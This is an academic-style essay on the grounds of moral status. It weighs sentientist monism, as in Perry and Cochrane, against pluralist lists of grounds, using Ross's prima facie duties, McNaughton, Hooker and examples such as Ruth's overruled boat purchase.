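An account that unified a list of grounds would derive from one premise about morality that sentience confers moral status and that agency does too. Such an account, if there is one, would be a gain. But two facts can look alike and have different explanations. The clear sky and a sapphire are both blue. The sky is blue because air scatters short wavelengths much more than long ones, while a sapphire is blue because it contains traces of iron and titanium, which absorb much of the yellow and red light. Saying that both send mainly short wavelengths to the eye only describes what they have in common.

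A single physics of light and matter lies behind both explanations, but physicists had to discover this, and nobody could have inferred it from the fact that both things are blue. Each explanation would also be correct even if no one had connected them. Moral status may be similar. A dog's pain may matter because it is bad for the dog, while an organism that feels nothing may matter, if it does, because it has ends of its own that people can thwart. Even if both have moral status, they may not have it for the same reason. Even philosophers who regard explanation as unification accept that scientists sometimes need several patterns of explanation, because no single pattern fits every case.

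Making a theory more unified can also make its explanations worse. Consider a theory on which a being has full moral status if it has sophisticated cognitive capacities or belongs to the human species. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, one possible drawback of such a theory is "the loss of a unified account", since one ground is psychological and the other biological. On this theory, a severely impaired human also has higher status than an equally impaired member of an intelligent Martian species, which seems arbitrary. A theorist can fix both problems by granting full status to members of any cognitively sophisticated species, so that both grounds depend on the value of sophisticated capacities.

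But then she has to explain why an individual should get its status from capacities that only other members of its species have. Jeff McMahan illustrates the problem by imagining cognitively enhanced "Superchimps". If they came to outnumber ordinary chimpanzees, the norm for the species would shift, and the ordinary chimpanzees would rise in moral status although nothing about them had changed. The repaired theory is more unified than the original, but its account of why impaired individuals have full status is no more convincing.

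### Why the list stops where it does

The question "Why does sentience confer moral status?" is ambiguous. The philosopher Bas van Fraassen holds that anyone who asks why something is so is always asking why it is so rather than something else. In discussing van Fraassen, Kitcher retells the story of a priest who asked Willie Sutton why he robbed banks. Sutton said that was where the money was, which explained why he robbed banks rather than, say, grocery shops. The priest presumably wanted to know why he robbed anyone. Similarly, the answer that pain is bad for whoever feels it may explain why sentience confers moral status rather than making no difference, but it does not explain why sentience is the only property that does.

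The selection question also applies to monists. In *Arbitrariness and the threshold for moral status*, Floris and Timmer require every theory, however short its list, to justify its choice of property. Fletcher likewise asks the hedonist why pleasure "and only pleasure" is good for us. Van der Deijl-Kloeg's phrase "all and only sentient beings" combines two claims. The first, that all sentient beings have moral status, is like any item on a pluralist's list. The second, that only they have it, rules out any other property as a ground.

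Singer defends the claim that only sentient beings have moral status by remarking that there would otherwise be nothing to take into account. The remark supports the claim if suffering and enjoyment are the only things worth taking into account, but his opponents deny that. Delon, in *Agential value*, argues that agency can contribute to a being's welfare and ground its moral status, and takes seriously the possibility of agents that are not sentient. He may be mistaken, but Singer's remark does not show it. Van der Deijl-Kloeg has a better answer, because he gives a reason for the claim, namely that nothing can be good or bad for a being without experiences. Someone who agrees with Delon will reply that things can go badly for an agent whose aims fail, whether or not it feels the failure, so much the same disagreement arises over this reason.

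Monists can also deal with the rival grounds one at a time. In their chapter *Moral Status*, DeGrazia and Millum do this for sacred objects. They doubt that such objects matter in themselves, because cultures and religions differ so much about what is sacred. They allow that someone who regards an object as sacred may have reason to treat it a certain way, and that other people may have reason to do the same out of regard for that person's interests. These reasons explain why desecrating a shrine seems wrong, even if the shrine has no moral status. A pluralist can use the same method for any ground she leaves off her list.

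A monist might object that exclusions need no explanation, because we assume that a thing lacks moral status until someone gives a reason to think otherwise. This rule is sensible, but it helps the pluralist just as much. Once she has given her reasons for three grounds, she can say that she knows of no good reason for a fourth.

To check his list of goods for omissions, Fletcher imagines two people who have exactly the same goods, then gives one of them something that is not on the list. If her life now seems better, the list may be too short, though he calls this evidence defeasible because the judgment may have some other source. A theorist of moral status can test her list of grounds in much the same way, by comparing two beings that have none of those grounds and differ only in the property she is testing. For example, if her list includes only the capacity to feel good or bad, she can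 test bare consciousness by comparing van der Deijl-Kloeg's robot with Neutral. A pluralist who finds a missing ground can add it to her list, but a monist has to give up monism if she cannot trace the new ground back to her own.

### Counting the unexplained claims

A complete theory of moral status has to settle whether each of Lovering's fourteen candidate properties is a ground. A monist about sentience accepts one and rejects thirteen, while a pluralist with three grounds accepts three and rejects eleven, so both have fourteen verdicts to defend.

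Monist and pluralist theories may differ in how many premises they need. If a monist can show that every ground must involve a level of welfare, and that only sentient beings have one, a single basic claim about what matters supports her answers about all fourteen properties. If she can't, and has to reject the other thirteen one by one, she may have as many unexplained claims as the pluralist. The pluralist needs three basic claims if her three grounds have nothing further in common, and she also needs some support for her exclusions.

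Every theory leaves something unexplained, so this is no objection to pluralism. Monists also can't use the selection question against pluralists without answering it themselves. They can still make the narrower complaint that pluralists typically have several unexplained claims where a successful monist has one. A theorist can be wrong about any of these claims, as Liao seems to have been about genes. Whether the extra claims count against pluralism even when each is plausible depends on whether simplicity is a reason to believe a moral theory.

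## The case for a single ground

The political theorist Matthew Wray Perry thinks simplicity is a reason to believe a moral theory, provided the theory explains at least as much as its rivals. In *Why Sentience Should be the Only Basis of Moral Status* (*Journal of Ethics*, 2024), he argues that it is redundant to add agency, empathy or sociality to sentience, as pluralists do, and that a theory without these additions explains more. He made much the same case about dignity, by which he means the status of having rights and intrinsic value, in *Dignity Beyond the Human* (2023).

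### Perry's argument from redundancy

The argument has three premises:

1. Sentience confers moral status.
2. The other properties on pluralists' lists matter only because they matter to beings that can feel.
3. A theory should not treat a property as a basic ground if it can already explain why that property matters.

Perry concludes that sentience is the only ground of moral status. Pluralists who list sentience as a ground accept premise 1 but deny that sentience is necessary for moral status. In *Defending Sentientism*, Browning argues against the philosopher Joshua Shepherd that it is necessary.

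The argument depends mostly on premise 2. In *Why is the New York Declaration on Animal Consciousness morally important?*, a post on the blog Justice Everywhere, Perry presents this premise as a test of redundancy. Rationality is valuable, he says, because it lets us achieve things and appreciate having achieved them. An eagle's eyesight and a dolphin's echolocation are valuable to the eagle and the dolphin for the same reason, since each animal has experiences that matter to it. He similarly says that trees and paintings get their value from beings that can value them, though he doesn't think this makes a tree any less important.

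Perry supports premise 3 with philosopher Jonathan Schaffer's distinction between primitive concepts, which nothing further explains, and derivative ones. Only primitive concepts make a theory less parsimonious. A chemist who already accepts hydrogen and oxygen adds no new primitive by accepting water. Similarly, if rationality gets its value from the capacity to value things, a theory that includes sentience already accounts for the value of rationality, and a pluralist who lists rationality separately adds an unnecessary primitive. Perry concedes that parsimony is a poor argument on its own, but claims that monism strikes a better balance between parsimony and explanatory power.

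Some pluralists count life as a ground of moral status because they think things can be good or bad for a plant. On what Perry takes to be the best account of this, something is good for a plant if it helps the plant's parts do what natural selection favoured them for doing. A cactus's roots absorb water because ancestors with such roots survived, so moist soil is good for the cactus. The account has the odd consequence that if a flytrap suddenly grew a stem that shot out and caught flies, the stem would not count as good for the plant, because it would have no history of selection. Perry also thinks plants' value to sentient beings is enough to explain why they matter. People who think it would be wrong to destroy the last forest on a planet without animals will disagree, since no one there values it, and Perry has to say that they are mistaken.

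Perry draws two conclusions that conflict with common opinion. The first is that the distinction between persons and nonpersons cannot hold, so ethical theories, public policies and research should treat animals as primary subjects alongside humans. The second is that people ought to favour animals' interests far more often than they suppose. Warren's objection about ploughing a field applies to Perry too, and other critics add that a monist would have to flip a coin when choosing between harming a dog and harming a human. Perry replies that a single ground can support different treatment, since causing needless pain to a dog, a human and a shrimp is the same kind of wrong but not to the same degree. A monist who has to choose between killing a dog and killing a woman with decades of plans ahead of her can say that the woman has more to lose.

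Neither conclusion follows from monism about grounds alone. DeGrazia and Millum also hold that sentience is the only ground, yet they reserve some rights for persons. Perry reaches his first conclusion because he is attacking a different form of pluralism, the view that a being with both sentience and agency has a different kind of moral status from a being with sentience alone. He sets aside the view that several properties each confer the same status. His second conclusion depends on how to weigh the interests of different beings, which the number of grounds doesn't settle. Warren has a long list of grounds and still recommends that people eat less meat.

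### Overruling a competent adult

Premise 2 has trouble with some wrongs that do not make anyone worse off. Suppose Ruth, who is sixty and clear-headed, decides to spend her savings on a boat and sail for a year. Her son is sure she would hate it. He phones the seller, pretends to speak for her and withdraws her offer, and she believes another buyer got there first. She spends the year at home, enjoys it exactly as much as she would have enjoyed sailing, and never finds out. Most people would say her son wronged her, even though she is no worse off.

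Ruth's son would have wronged her even if he had excellent evidence about what she would enjoy and turned out to be right. A monist could say that interference of this kind usually turns out badly, because people tend to know their own lives best. That explains why sons should not make a habit of it, but not why he would have wronged her in this case.

A monist could also say that running one's own life is good for a person, whatever it feels like. Ruth would then be worse off in one respect. Sentience could still be the only ground if such goods are good only for beings that can feel. But we can suppose that staying at home brought her some other good, such as a new friendship, that exactly made up for the loss. Ruth would then be no worse off overall, but she would still have a complaint against her son.

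Perry can offer a better explanation, because he cares about what beings value as well as how they feel. Ruth valued the voyage, and her son could frustrate what she valued without making her worse off or her finding out. However, if another buyer really had got there first, he would have frustrated the same wish without wronging her. A father who hides the matches from his five-year-old also frustrates something the child values, and he does no wrong either. Ruth's son seems to have wronged her because the decision was hers to make and she was competent to make it. The philosopher Marc Wilcox similarly argues in *Animals and the Agency Account of Moral Status* (2020) that agents should have authority over their own actions regardless of the effect on their well-being, and that sentience cannot easily explain obligations of this kind.

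The monist's best answer is to separate what gives Ruth moral status from what determines her particular claims. In Perry's example, there are special ways to wrong someone with a broken leg, such as making him take the stairs, but nobody thinks that broken legs confer moral status. Likewise, Ruth might have moral status because she is sentient, and her competence might affect only what people owe her. If so, the case doesn't show that autonomy is a ground, and it doesn't refute monism about grounds.

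Perry's own argument does less well. A broken leg is relevant because it makes the stairs hurt more, so the person's welfare explains its relevance. Ruth's welfare doesn't explain why her competence is relevant, since we have stipulated that she loses nothing overall. The monist therefore seems to need a second basic claim, that the decisions of a competent being have authority. That claim would make premise 2 false of autonomy, even if autonomy confers no moral status. It would also threaten the conclusion that there is no distinction between persons and nonpersons, because the beings whose decisions have this authority are roughly those philosophers call persons.

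Pluralists will ask why this authority should depend on having feelings. Some philosophers distinguish a morality of respect, which protects people's autonomy, from a morality of humanity, which protects their welfare. In *Once More Without Feeling*, Mogensen argues that there could be individuals whose autonomy merits respect even though nothing is good or bad for them. Ruth's case doesn't show whether he is right, because she has both autonomy and feelings. Testing the two views would require a being that governed itself but felt nothing, and monists and pluralists would probably disagree about that being too.

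### When simplicity is evidence

Being easier to remember and apply doesn't make a simple theory more likely to be true, but simplicity sometimes goes along with evidence. Suppose a woman looks up at a neighbour's window on ten evenings and sees the same man each time. If he lives alone, he is the only person she could have seen. If he shares the flat with one other person, and each is equally likely to be at the window, the chance of seeing the same person all ten times is 2 × (1/2)¹⁰, or 1 in 512. So what she saw favours the hypothesis of one occupant by 512 to 1. That hypothesis is simpler, but it does well because it ruled out nearly everything else she might have seen. If she sees someone else there on the eleventh evening, the hypothesis will fail despite its simplicity.

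Monism about sentience similarly rules out a lot. It fits our judgments only if every being that seems to matter for its own sake can feel, whereas a theory that lists life, sentience and agency would fit many other patterns. If everyone who thought carefully about trees, species, embryos and animals agreed that only the sentient ones mattered for their own sakes, that would be strong evidence for monism. But people disagree about trees, species and embryos, and the monist has to say that those who see moral status in a tree are mistaken. She may be right, but she needs an argument for this, and the simplicity of her theory does not provide one.

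The number of possible lists is also a good reason to be wary of any particular one. Suppose that, before considering any cases, we give monism and pluralism equal probability, and divide each half equally among the 14 monist and 16,369 pluralist theories that Lovering's properties allow. Each monist theory then starts with a probability of 1 in 28, and each pluralist theory with 1 in 32,738. The evidence would have to favor a particular list, such as "life, sentience and agency", over "sentience" by a factor of about 1,170 to make the two equally probable. This gives us no reason to think that there is only one ground, since pluralism as a whole still has a probability of one half. The even split is an assumption, though. If we gave all 16,383 theories the same probability, monism would start with a probability of less than 1 in 1,000.

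Scientists can defend their preference for simpler theories by pointing to past successes, such as the use of Newton's few laws to predict where Neptune would be found. Moral philosophers can't do the same, because they have no comparable way to check whether the simpler moral theories turned out to be true.

None of this counts against the idea behind Perry's third premise, that if sentience explains everything agency would explain, no one has a reason to add agency to the list. But a lack of reasons to believe something is not always evidence against it. If a blown fuse explains why a lamp went out, an electrician has no reason to suspect the bulb, though the bulb may have failed as well. Moral reasons often overlap like this. Killing Ruth would be wrong both because it would deprive her of good years and because she has not agreed to it, and either reason would be enough. So even if all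 of Perry's premises were true, they would show only that pluralism is unsupported, not that it is false.

### Agency as the only ground

Wilcox proposes a rival monist theory on which agency, the capacity for intentional action, is the only ground of moral status. Older theories of this kind have trouble with animals because they make sophisticated reasoning a requirement. Wilcox avoids this problem by arguing that all sentient beings are agents and all agents are sentient, which he calls the Co-Extension Thesis.

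The argument from sentience to agency starts with pleasure. On a popular theory, a sensation is pleasant when it satisfies a desire for that sensation for its own sake. A grower who tastes a cherry only to find out whether his crop is ripe gets no pleasure from the taste, even if he learns what he hoped to. If this theory is right, a being that can feel pleasure must have desires. To act on a desire, it also needs some idea of how to satisfy it. Philosophers dispute whether animals have beliefs, but Wilcox thinks a mental map, which is simpler than a belief, is enough. Many animals, including rats, turtles and fish, seem to have mental maps of their surroundings. A person uses such a map to find something in a messy office even if he could not tell a colleague over the phone where it is. When a fish wants food and has a map of where food tends to be, it has a reason to swim there.

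Acting for a reason doesn't require thinking about it. Wilcox's examples are a tennis player, who has no time to deliberate between shots, and a driver who reaches the beach and can't remember the journey. Both act for reasons, and an animal can do the same. Wilcox rejects the view, held by some philosophers, that real agency requires the ability to step back and endorse or reject one's own motives. Wilcox argues that if acting on one's strongest desire leaves one without control, then so does endorsing a desire because of one's strongest second-order motive.

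Wilcox also argues that any agent must be sentient. An agent who opens the fridge to get food must want food, and if she wants food only for the sake of something else, she must want that other thing. Eventually she must want something for its own sake, or she would have no motive to act. Satisfying such a desire is pleasant, according to the theory of pleasure he relies on, so any agent can feel pleasure. He applies this even to a mind that has no body or senses and wants only to do mental arithmetic.

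The last step is the weakest. A being that wants something for its own sake need not feel anything when the desire comes true. For example, Fletcher's woman who wants there to be life on a distant planet may never learn that there is. The theory of pleasure implies at most that a being must have desires to feel pleasure, and it does not follow that every being with desires feels pleasure. So Wilcox has not ruled out Delon's agents without sentience, though his thesis could still be true of all the animals that actually exist.

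If the same animals have both sentience and agency, then no judgment about which animals matter can decide between the two grounds. Both theories include dogs and fish, and both exclude daffodils. So the monist also faces the selection question, because she has to say why her single ground is sentience rather than agency. Parsimony doesn't help, since each theory has one ground. Perry's test of redundancy doesn't help much either, because it works in both directions. Perry says that agency matters because it helps sentient beings get what they value. Wilcox can reply that feelings matter because they involve the satisfaction or frustration of final desires, which are desires for things for their own sake. He argues that a chocolate cake does nothing for someone with no desires that bear on it, and concludes that nothing could be good or bad for a being with no final desires.

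Two theories can cover the same animals and still explain different things, just as roughly the same animals have hearts and kidneys but only the heart pumps blood. So the best way to choose between Perry and Wilcox is to ask what each can explain. Wilcox can easily explain Ruth's complaint, because he thinks agents have a claim against interference even when it would do them no harm. But he has to extend a weaker claim of the same kind to animals, so that a woman who drags her dog to the vet does something that counts against her, though the dog's limited understanding and need for treatment justify it. Some people will find this right and others will find it silly. Perry seems to explain better why pain is bad. When a dog breaks its leg, the obvious explanation of why this is bad for the dog is that it hurts, and it is not clear that we learn anything more from hearing that the dog has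 a frustrated desire not to be in pain.

Each single ground seems to handle one kind of case better than the other, and a pluralist can take this as a reason to list both. If the Co-Extension Thesis is true, her longer list gives moral status to exactly the same beings as either monist theory. The monists' remaining advantage is having one fewer basic claim, and they lose it if they need an extra principle for the kind of case their own ground handles badly.

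### Whether sentience is one capacity

Monists who choose sentience also assume that it is a single property. The political philosopher Alasdair Cochrane argued in *Sentientist Politics* (2018) that all sentient animals have equal moral worth, and described sentient beings as able to experience the world and their place in it. Valadez replies in *Problems with Sentientist Politics* that this description combines several capacities, which animals have in very different forms.

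He cites research on self-awareness. Nearly every sentient animal probably has some awareness of its own body, since without it the animal might eat its own limbs. Apes and dolphins are commonly aware of their place in a group, but chuckwalla lizards, which rarely interact except to mate, probably have very little of this awareness. Some animals also seem to be aware of their own states of mind. Researchers trained a dolphin called Natua to tell high sounds from low ones for food, then made the sounds more and more alike. When they gave him a button for skipping a trial, he used it on the hard ones. In another study, chimpanzees had to walk to a separate place to collect their reward. They were more likely to set off when they had answered correctly, even though nobody had told them whether they were right.

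Valadez also points out that apes can remember particular episodes and may suffer lifelong trauma from abuse when young, while frogs and crickets probably cannot. Cochrane had objected to basing moral worth on moral agency because people have agency to different degrees, so their worth would have to differ too. Valadez replies that this objection, if it is good, seems to apply equally to sentience. He concludes that sentient animals have different levels of moral status, which he would assign according to their vulnerability and developmental needs.

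The legal scholar Raffael Fasel has made a similar charge, comparing sentience to a dimmer switch. Cochrane (2026), in *In defence of sentient rights*, answers that even a dim light is either on or off. A gorilla's experiences are very different from a goldfish's and probably richer, and its interest in staying alive is often stronger, since it can plan further ahead. But each animal either has the capacity for experience or lacks it, and Cochrane thinks having it is enough for equal worth. He accepts that it is uncertain whether insects and fetuses are sentient, but this uncertainty doesn't mean that they are partly sentient.

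Most of Valadez's evidence does not bear on monism about grounds. If sentience is just the capacity for experiences that feel good or bad, a dolphin that knows when it is unsure has a further ability, and a toad without that ability may still be sentient. Cochrane invited the criticism by including self-awareness in his earlier description of sentience. Trauma in apes is more relevant because it is a kind of suffering, but it shows that apes can suffer in more ways than frogs can, not that frogs lack moral status. Valadez's evidence counts against the claim that all sentient beings have equal worth, which a monist about grounds need not accept.

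Even if sentience does come in degrees, Cochrane thinks a theorist could set a threshold, for instance at having interests of a certain type or strength, and treat every being above it as an equal. He admits that any such threshold is hard to justify, but thinks the problem is worse for theories of personhood because they have to set a level for each of several capacities, such as empathy, moral reasoning and an understanding of oneself over time, whereas sentience is only one.

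Even on the narrow definition, someone could ask why sentience counts as one capacity. One being might be able to suffer but never enjoy anything, while another might be able to enjoy things but never suffer. Both seem to have moral status, yet they have no good or bad feelings in common. The definition covers both only because it contains the word "or", and a pluralist's list is also a set of properties joined by "or".

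Cochrane answers that all good and bad experiences translate into "a single currency of interests", meaning whatever makes a life go well or badly for the individual who lives it. Both imaginary beings have a stake in how their lives go. But then having a stake seems to confer moral status, and feeling is a way of having one. An advocate of agency can say that agents have a stake in whether their aims succeed, and an advocate of life can say that a cactus has a stake in getting water. To keep sentience as the only ground, Cochrane needs to show that nothing without feelings can have a stake in anything.

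## Replying from value pluralism

Cochrane's single currency of interests will appeal to anyone who expects one thing to lie behind all moral status. Value pluralists see no reason to expect this. They think there is more than one basic value and that these values do not reduce to a single one. On their view a friendship and a mathematical proof can both be worth having, even if no further thing makes them both worthwhile. A value pluralist can answer the charge that a list of grounds is ad hoc as follows:

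1. There are several basic values.
2. If there are several basic values, we should expect several grounds of moral status.
3. So critics who demand a single ground are asking for something they have no reason to think exists.

This reply follows W. D. Ross's earlier defense of a list of duties against opponents who wanted a single principle.

### Ross's list of duties

G. E. Moore and Hastings Rashdall, Ross's main opponents, thought people have only one basic duty, to produce as much good as they can. Ross (1930), in *The Right and the Good*, replied that this oversimplifies our relations with one another. All your neighbours are people you could benefit, but one may also be your creditor, or someone to whom you made a promise. Suppose you can do Edward 100 units of good by keeping a promise to him, or do James 101 units of good by breaking it. Moore's principle requires you to break the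 promise, but Ross thought it would take a much bigger difference to justify that.

W. D. Ross proposed that people have basic duties to keep their promises, make up for wrongs they have done, return favours, see that people are as happy as they deserve to be, do good to others, improve themselves, and not injure anyone. He called these prima facie duties, because each counts for or against an action without settling what to do. If you are on your way to meet a friend for coffee and come across an accident, your promise is still a reason to go to the café, but you ought to stay and help.

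Ross wrote that there is "nothing arbitrary" about these duties, since each rests on a circumstance that nobody could seriously think morally irrelevant. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *William David Ross* (2010), H. W. B. Joseph objected in 1931 that our obligations are "not a heap of unrelated obligations". Forty years later John Rawls made a different complaint. He called theories of this type "half a conception" because, he said, they give people no reasonable way to weigh one duty against another. Warren's list of principles has ranking clauses, so it answers Rawls's complaint better than Ross's list does, but it answers Joseph's no better.

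Ross considered the objection that his list of duties was unsystematic. He replied that his opponents had compiled their own list of goods in the same way, by reflecting on what we really think. Moore believed that several things are good in themselves, and he had not derived them from anything more basic. Ross added that there is no reason to assume in advance that all duties have the same basis. Sometimes he had to do something because he had promised to, and sometimes because he had wronged somebody, and he could not see how to reduce either reason to the other. He would have welcomed a single basis for the list if anyone had found one, but he did not want "a hastily reached simplicity".

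The point about Moore's goods also applies to moral status. If a philosopher thinks that a good life has several independent ingredients but complains that Warren's grounds have no common basis, they have to explain why a list is acceptable in one case and not the other. This argument doesn't work against a consistent hedonist, who thinks that pleasure is the only good and sentience the only ground of moral status. Ross thought it clear on reflection that pleasure is not the only thing good in itself, but a hedonist would not have accepted that.

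### McNaughton's answer to the heap complaint

David McNaughton (1996), in *An Unconnected Heap of Duties?*, argues that Ross's theory has more order than his critics noticed, because it distinguishes basic duties from derived ones. The duty not to lie is derived, because a lie usually injures the person who hears it, and it also breaks an unspoken promise, made by entering into conversation, to say what one really thinks. When neither reason applies, there is no duty. For example, the card game Cheat requires players to lie, and McNaughton thinks there is arguably nothing wrong at all with lying to one's children while playing it. Ross also thought the duty to obey the law rests on gratitude, an implicit promise, and the good that obedience does. If a very bad government does no good, one of those reasons is missing and the duty is weaker.

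People can use this distinction to argue for a shorter list by showing that an item is derived, or for a longer one by finding a consideration that no item accounts for. Ross shortened his own list to five because he decided that happiness in proportion to merit is one of the goods that people should produce anyway, and that improving oneself is part of producing good in general. David Phillips, a more recent defender of Ross, would also drop the duty not to injure others. He thinks that wanting to harm someone is an evil in its own right, which helps explain why harming people is worse than failing to help them.

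One can do the same with Warren's list by treating her principles about other people's attributions and about domestic animals as derived. That might leave life, sentience and agency, perhaps with something more to cover infants and ecosystems. A critic who calls Warren's theory a heap should attack this shorter list.

The critic can still complain that the basic items have no connection with one another. McNaughton compares this to complaining that Euclid's geometry is not a system because it has five axioms. The axioms work together to cover the whole subject. The history of geometry partly supports him. For some two thousand years mathematicians tried to derive Euclid's fifth axiom, about parallel lines, from the other four. In the nineteenth century they discovered that replacing it with a different axiom gives another geometry that is just as consistent. So a good system may need an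 axiom that it cannot derive from the others. But the consistency of these geometries did not settle which of them described physical space. Similarly, a list of grounds for moral status can be orderly and complete without being correct.

McNaughton looks for other connections between the basic duties that do not reduce them to one. Ross sorted some of them into pairs, such as duties that rest on my own past acts and duties that rest on other people's. McNaughton finds this little help, because the scheme has no place for the duty not to injure others and does not determine which duties belong in each category. Other people's past acts include injuries as well as favours, yet most of us think there is a duty of gratitude and no duty of revenge. Warren's division between principles that rest on a being's own properties and principles that rest on its relations has the same weakness. It does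 not explain why an ecological role can raise a being's moral status when fame, which is also a relation to others, cannot.

One can have a duty to help a complete stranger, so not all duties rest on relationships, though Ross might seem to suggest that they do. The remaining option McNaughton considers is to derive all the duties from a common base, as Kant tried to do by asking whether the maxim of an action could be a universal law. Robert Audi thinks Ross could have accepted such a base, since a claim can be evident on reflection and also follow from a theory. McNaughton leaves open whether the duties would still be distinct if they all followed from the same theory.

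Lists of grounds for moral status also face a difficulty that Ross's list of duties does not, because some of the proposed grounds are widely disputed. Hardly anyone denies that a promise counts for something. Sentience meets Ross's standard just as easily, since few people would seriously claim that a dog's pain is morally irrelevant. Being alive does not meet it, since many careful people think that a blade of grass does not matter for its own sake. A pluralist can expect most people to agree that including sentience is not arbitrary, but she needs an argument for including life.

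### One principle behind several duties

Brad Hooker accepts several duties much like Ross's and thinks that one principle unifies them. According to a review of his book *Ideal Code, Real World*, the principle is that an act is wrong if and only if it breaks the code of rules that would have the highest expected value if the overwhelming majority of people in each new generation internalised it. Hooker measures this value by well-being, with some priority for the worst off, and subtracts the costs of getting people to internalise the code.

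If nearly everyone had internalised a rule requiring them to keep their promises, people could make plans together, so the best code would probably include it. But rules take effort to teach. Suppose a code with five rules would bring 100 units of benefit, less 20 for the effort of teaching it. A sixth rule that added 3 units of benefit and 5 units of teaching effort would make the code worse, so the list would stop at five. Hooker can therefore explain why each rule is on the list and why the list ends where it does, while Ross doesn't try to explain why his stops where it does.

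In *Rag-bags, Disputes and Moral Pluralism*, Berys Gaut (1999) replies to Hooker on behalf of pluralists. Gaut mainly argues that pluralists do not need a further principle, because a general procedure of rational justification can tie their principles together. He also objects that Hooker's formulation makes what is right depend on what the next generation will be like. If our children were deeply stupid they might need simpler rules, and if they were saintly we could make more demanding ones. Gaut asks why our duties should depend on our children's dispositions, though he grants that Hooker could probably adjust the details.

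Warren's method of reflective equilibrium is a procedure of this kind, and it connects her principles in the sense that they have all passed the same test. But a test of which principles to believe need not explain why they are true. Similarly, one blood test can detect several diseases that have nothing else in common.

Hooker's principle has a different problem as a model for moral status. To compare two codes, we have to add up well-being, so we must first decide whose well-being to include. If we include the well-being of dogs, we have already granted that dogs matter. If we include only the well-being of people, we may still get a rule against cruelty to animals, provided that cruel people tend to be dangerous neighbours. But that would be Kant's reason for not mistreating animals, which gives the animals themselves no moral status. So Hooker might explain why we have several kinds of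 duty to beings that matter, but he has to assume an answer to which beings do.

A single principle can still be worth having. In the 1930s W. A. Pickard-Cambridge pressed Ross with promises that seem to lapse. Suppose Chuck promises to put a new string on Peter's violin, and Peter then falls ill and can never play again. Most people would release Chuck from his promise. A principle of producing good explains this, because the string would benefit nobody. Ross had to say that both men had assumed an unspoken condition. In another case, Anne agrees to pay a poor man $100 in six months, and he wins the lottery before the money is due. Ross explained that she had promised to pay a poor man, and he was no longer poor. The single principle covers both cases, while Ross has to interpret each promise separately.

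The same principle also goes wrong in a case Ross imagined. A dying man hands over his property to a friend, who promises to pass it on to a third person. The third person knows nothing about this, and a fourth person could make better use of the property. If the friend gives it to the fourth person, nobody will be disappointed and nobody's trust in promises will suffer. Ross called this breach of trust "outrageous", and most people would agree. So a theorist of moral status has good reason to want a common source for her grounds, since it could guide her in cases her list does not mention, but she may have to give up some judgments she is sure of.

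### Values, principles and grounds

Suppose that Ross was right about duties. The reply from value pluralism starts from a claim about values and ends with a claim about which beings matter, and his list is not obviously about either. There are three views to keep apart:

- Pluralism about values: several things are good in themselves, and their goodness does not come from a single source.
- Pluralism about principles: people have several basic duties.
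- Pluralism about grounds: several properties are each sufficient for moral status.

Moore was a pluralist about values and a monist about principles, since he thought that many things are good and that our only basic duty is to produce as much good as possible. Someone could also hold the reverse view, thinking that pleasure is the only good but that we should sometimes keep a promise even when breaking it would produce more pleasure.

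Ross was a pluralist about both values and principles, but Skelton (2024), in *Hierarchy and Heterarchy in Ross's Theories of the Right and the Good*, points out that he structured the two differently. Ross gave duties no fixed order. Keeping a promise normally comes before doing good, but not if the good is great enough. He did put goods in a fixed order, because he thought that no amount of pleasure equals any amount of virtue. Skelton finds this implausible, since it seems worth losing a little virtue to prevent a great deal of pain.

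Pluralism about values can be combined with monism about the grounds of moral status. Objective-list theories of well-being, such as Fletcher's, hold that several different things are good for people whether or not they want them. Christopher Rice defends a list that can include loving relationships, meaningful knowledge, autonomy, achievement and pleasure, and he does not think these goods share an underlying feature that makes them good. Suppose Nadia agrees with Rice about well-being, and agrees with DeGrazia and Millum that all and only sentient beings have moral status. She thinks achievement and knowledge make a life better, but only if it is the life of a being that can feel. Nadia's views are consistent, so one can accept premise 1 of the reply and deny its conclusion.

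Some values do not depend on anyone's welfare. Moore thought that a beautiful world would be better than an ugly one even if nobody ever saw either. Someone who agrees may want to preserve a waterfall for its beauty without thinking that anyone could wrong the waterfall.

One can also be a pluralist about grounds without being a pluralist about values. Someone might think that pleasure is the only good thing, but that we owe decent treatment to every human being, even one who will never be conscious again. This view has two grounds of moral status, sentience and being human, but only one value. It is unusual, and it requires denying that all our duties are duties to produce good, but it is consistent.

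Ross's list does not imply pluralism about grounds either. According to Ross, the duty of beneficence rests on the fact that there are other beings whose condition we can improve "in respect of virtue, or of intelligence, or of pleasure". He mentions three goods but gives a single description of the beings we ought to benefit. The other duties add detail about what we owe to particular beings. A promise to Edward gives you a duty to Edward that you do not have to James, but the promise is not what makes Edward matter. If it were, you could give moral status to a stone by promising it something. So a person could accept all five of Ross's duties and still think that we owe them only to beings that can feel.

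### The missing premise

To reach its conclusion, the reply needs a premise that connects values with moral status. It could be this:

The bridge premise is that at least two of the basic values each give moral status to a being that has that value and lacks the other.

The premise could fail in two ways. A value may not confer moral status at all, as with the beauty of the waterfall. Or one value might never occur without another. If only a being with feelings could govern itself, every autonomous being would also be sentient, and a monist could say that its sentience alone gave it moral status.

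The best case for the bridge premise starts from Ruth, whose son wronged her by overruling her even though she lost nothing on balance. Her welfare and her authority over her own decisions both give people reasons to treat her in certain ways for her own sake, and neither reason is easily reduced to the other. If both reasons are basic, each should hold without the other. A being that governed itself but felt nothing would then have a claim not to be overruled, just as a baby, who feels but does not govern itself, has a claim not to be hurt. Mogensen can therefore match each of his two grounds to a different way of wronging someone, rather than merely listing them.

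The weak step in this argument is the idea that a reason that holds for Ruth would also hold for a being that shared only the relevant feature with her. The fact that a statement is a lie is a reason not to make it in ordinary conversation, but not in the card game Cheat. A monist can similarly say that Ruth's decisions have authority because she can feel, and that an unfeeling being's decisions would have none. A pluralist will answer that lying is different because the duty not to lie is derived, while the authority of a competent person's decisions is basic. But monists and pluralists disagree about whether that authority is basic, so this answer assumes what the pluralist needs to show.

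Even if the argument succeeds, it supports only sentience and autonomy as grounds. Nobody has an equally clear example of a wrong done to a plant that hurts no one and overrules no one's choices. Uprooting the last oak may wrong the oak, but that claim lacks the nearly universal acceptance that the judgment about Ruth has. So a pluralist who wants to include life as a ground needs a separate argument for the bridge premise in the case of plants.

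### Borrowing arguments from rival theories

Environmental philosophers have had a similar dispute. The law professor Christopher Stone, who asked in 1972 whether trees should have legal standing, argued in *Earth and Other Ethics* (1987) that no single set of principles could govern our treatment of persons, animals, lakes and species, and that people should use different moral frameworks for different kinds of thing. Callicott, whose community-based theory Warren criticises, replied in *The Case against Moral Pluralism* (1990).

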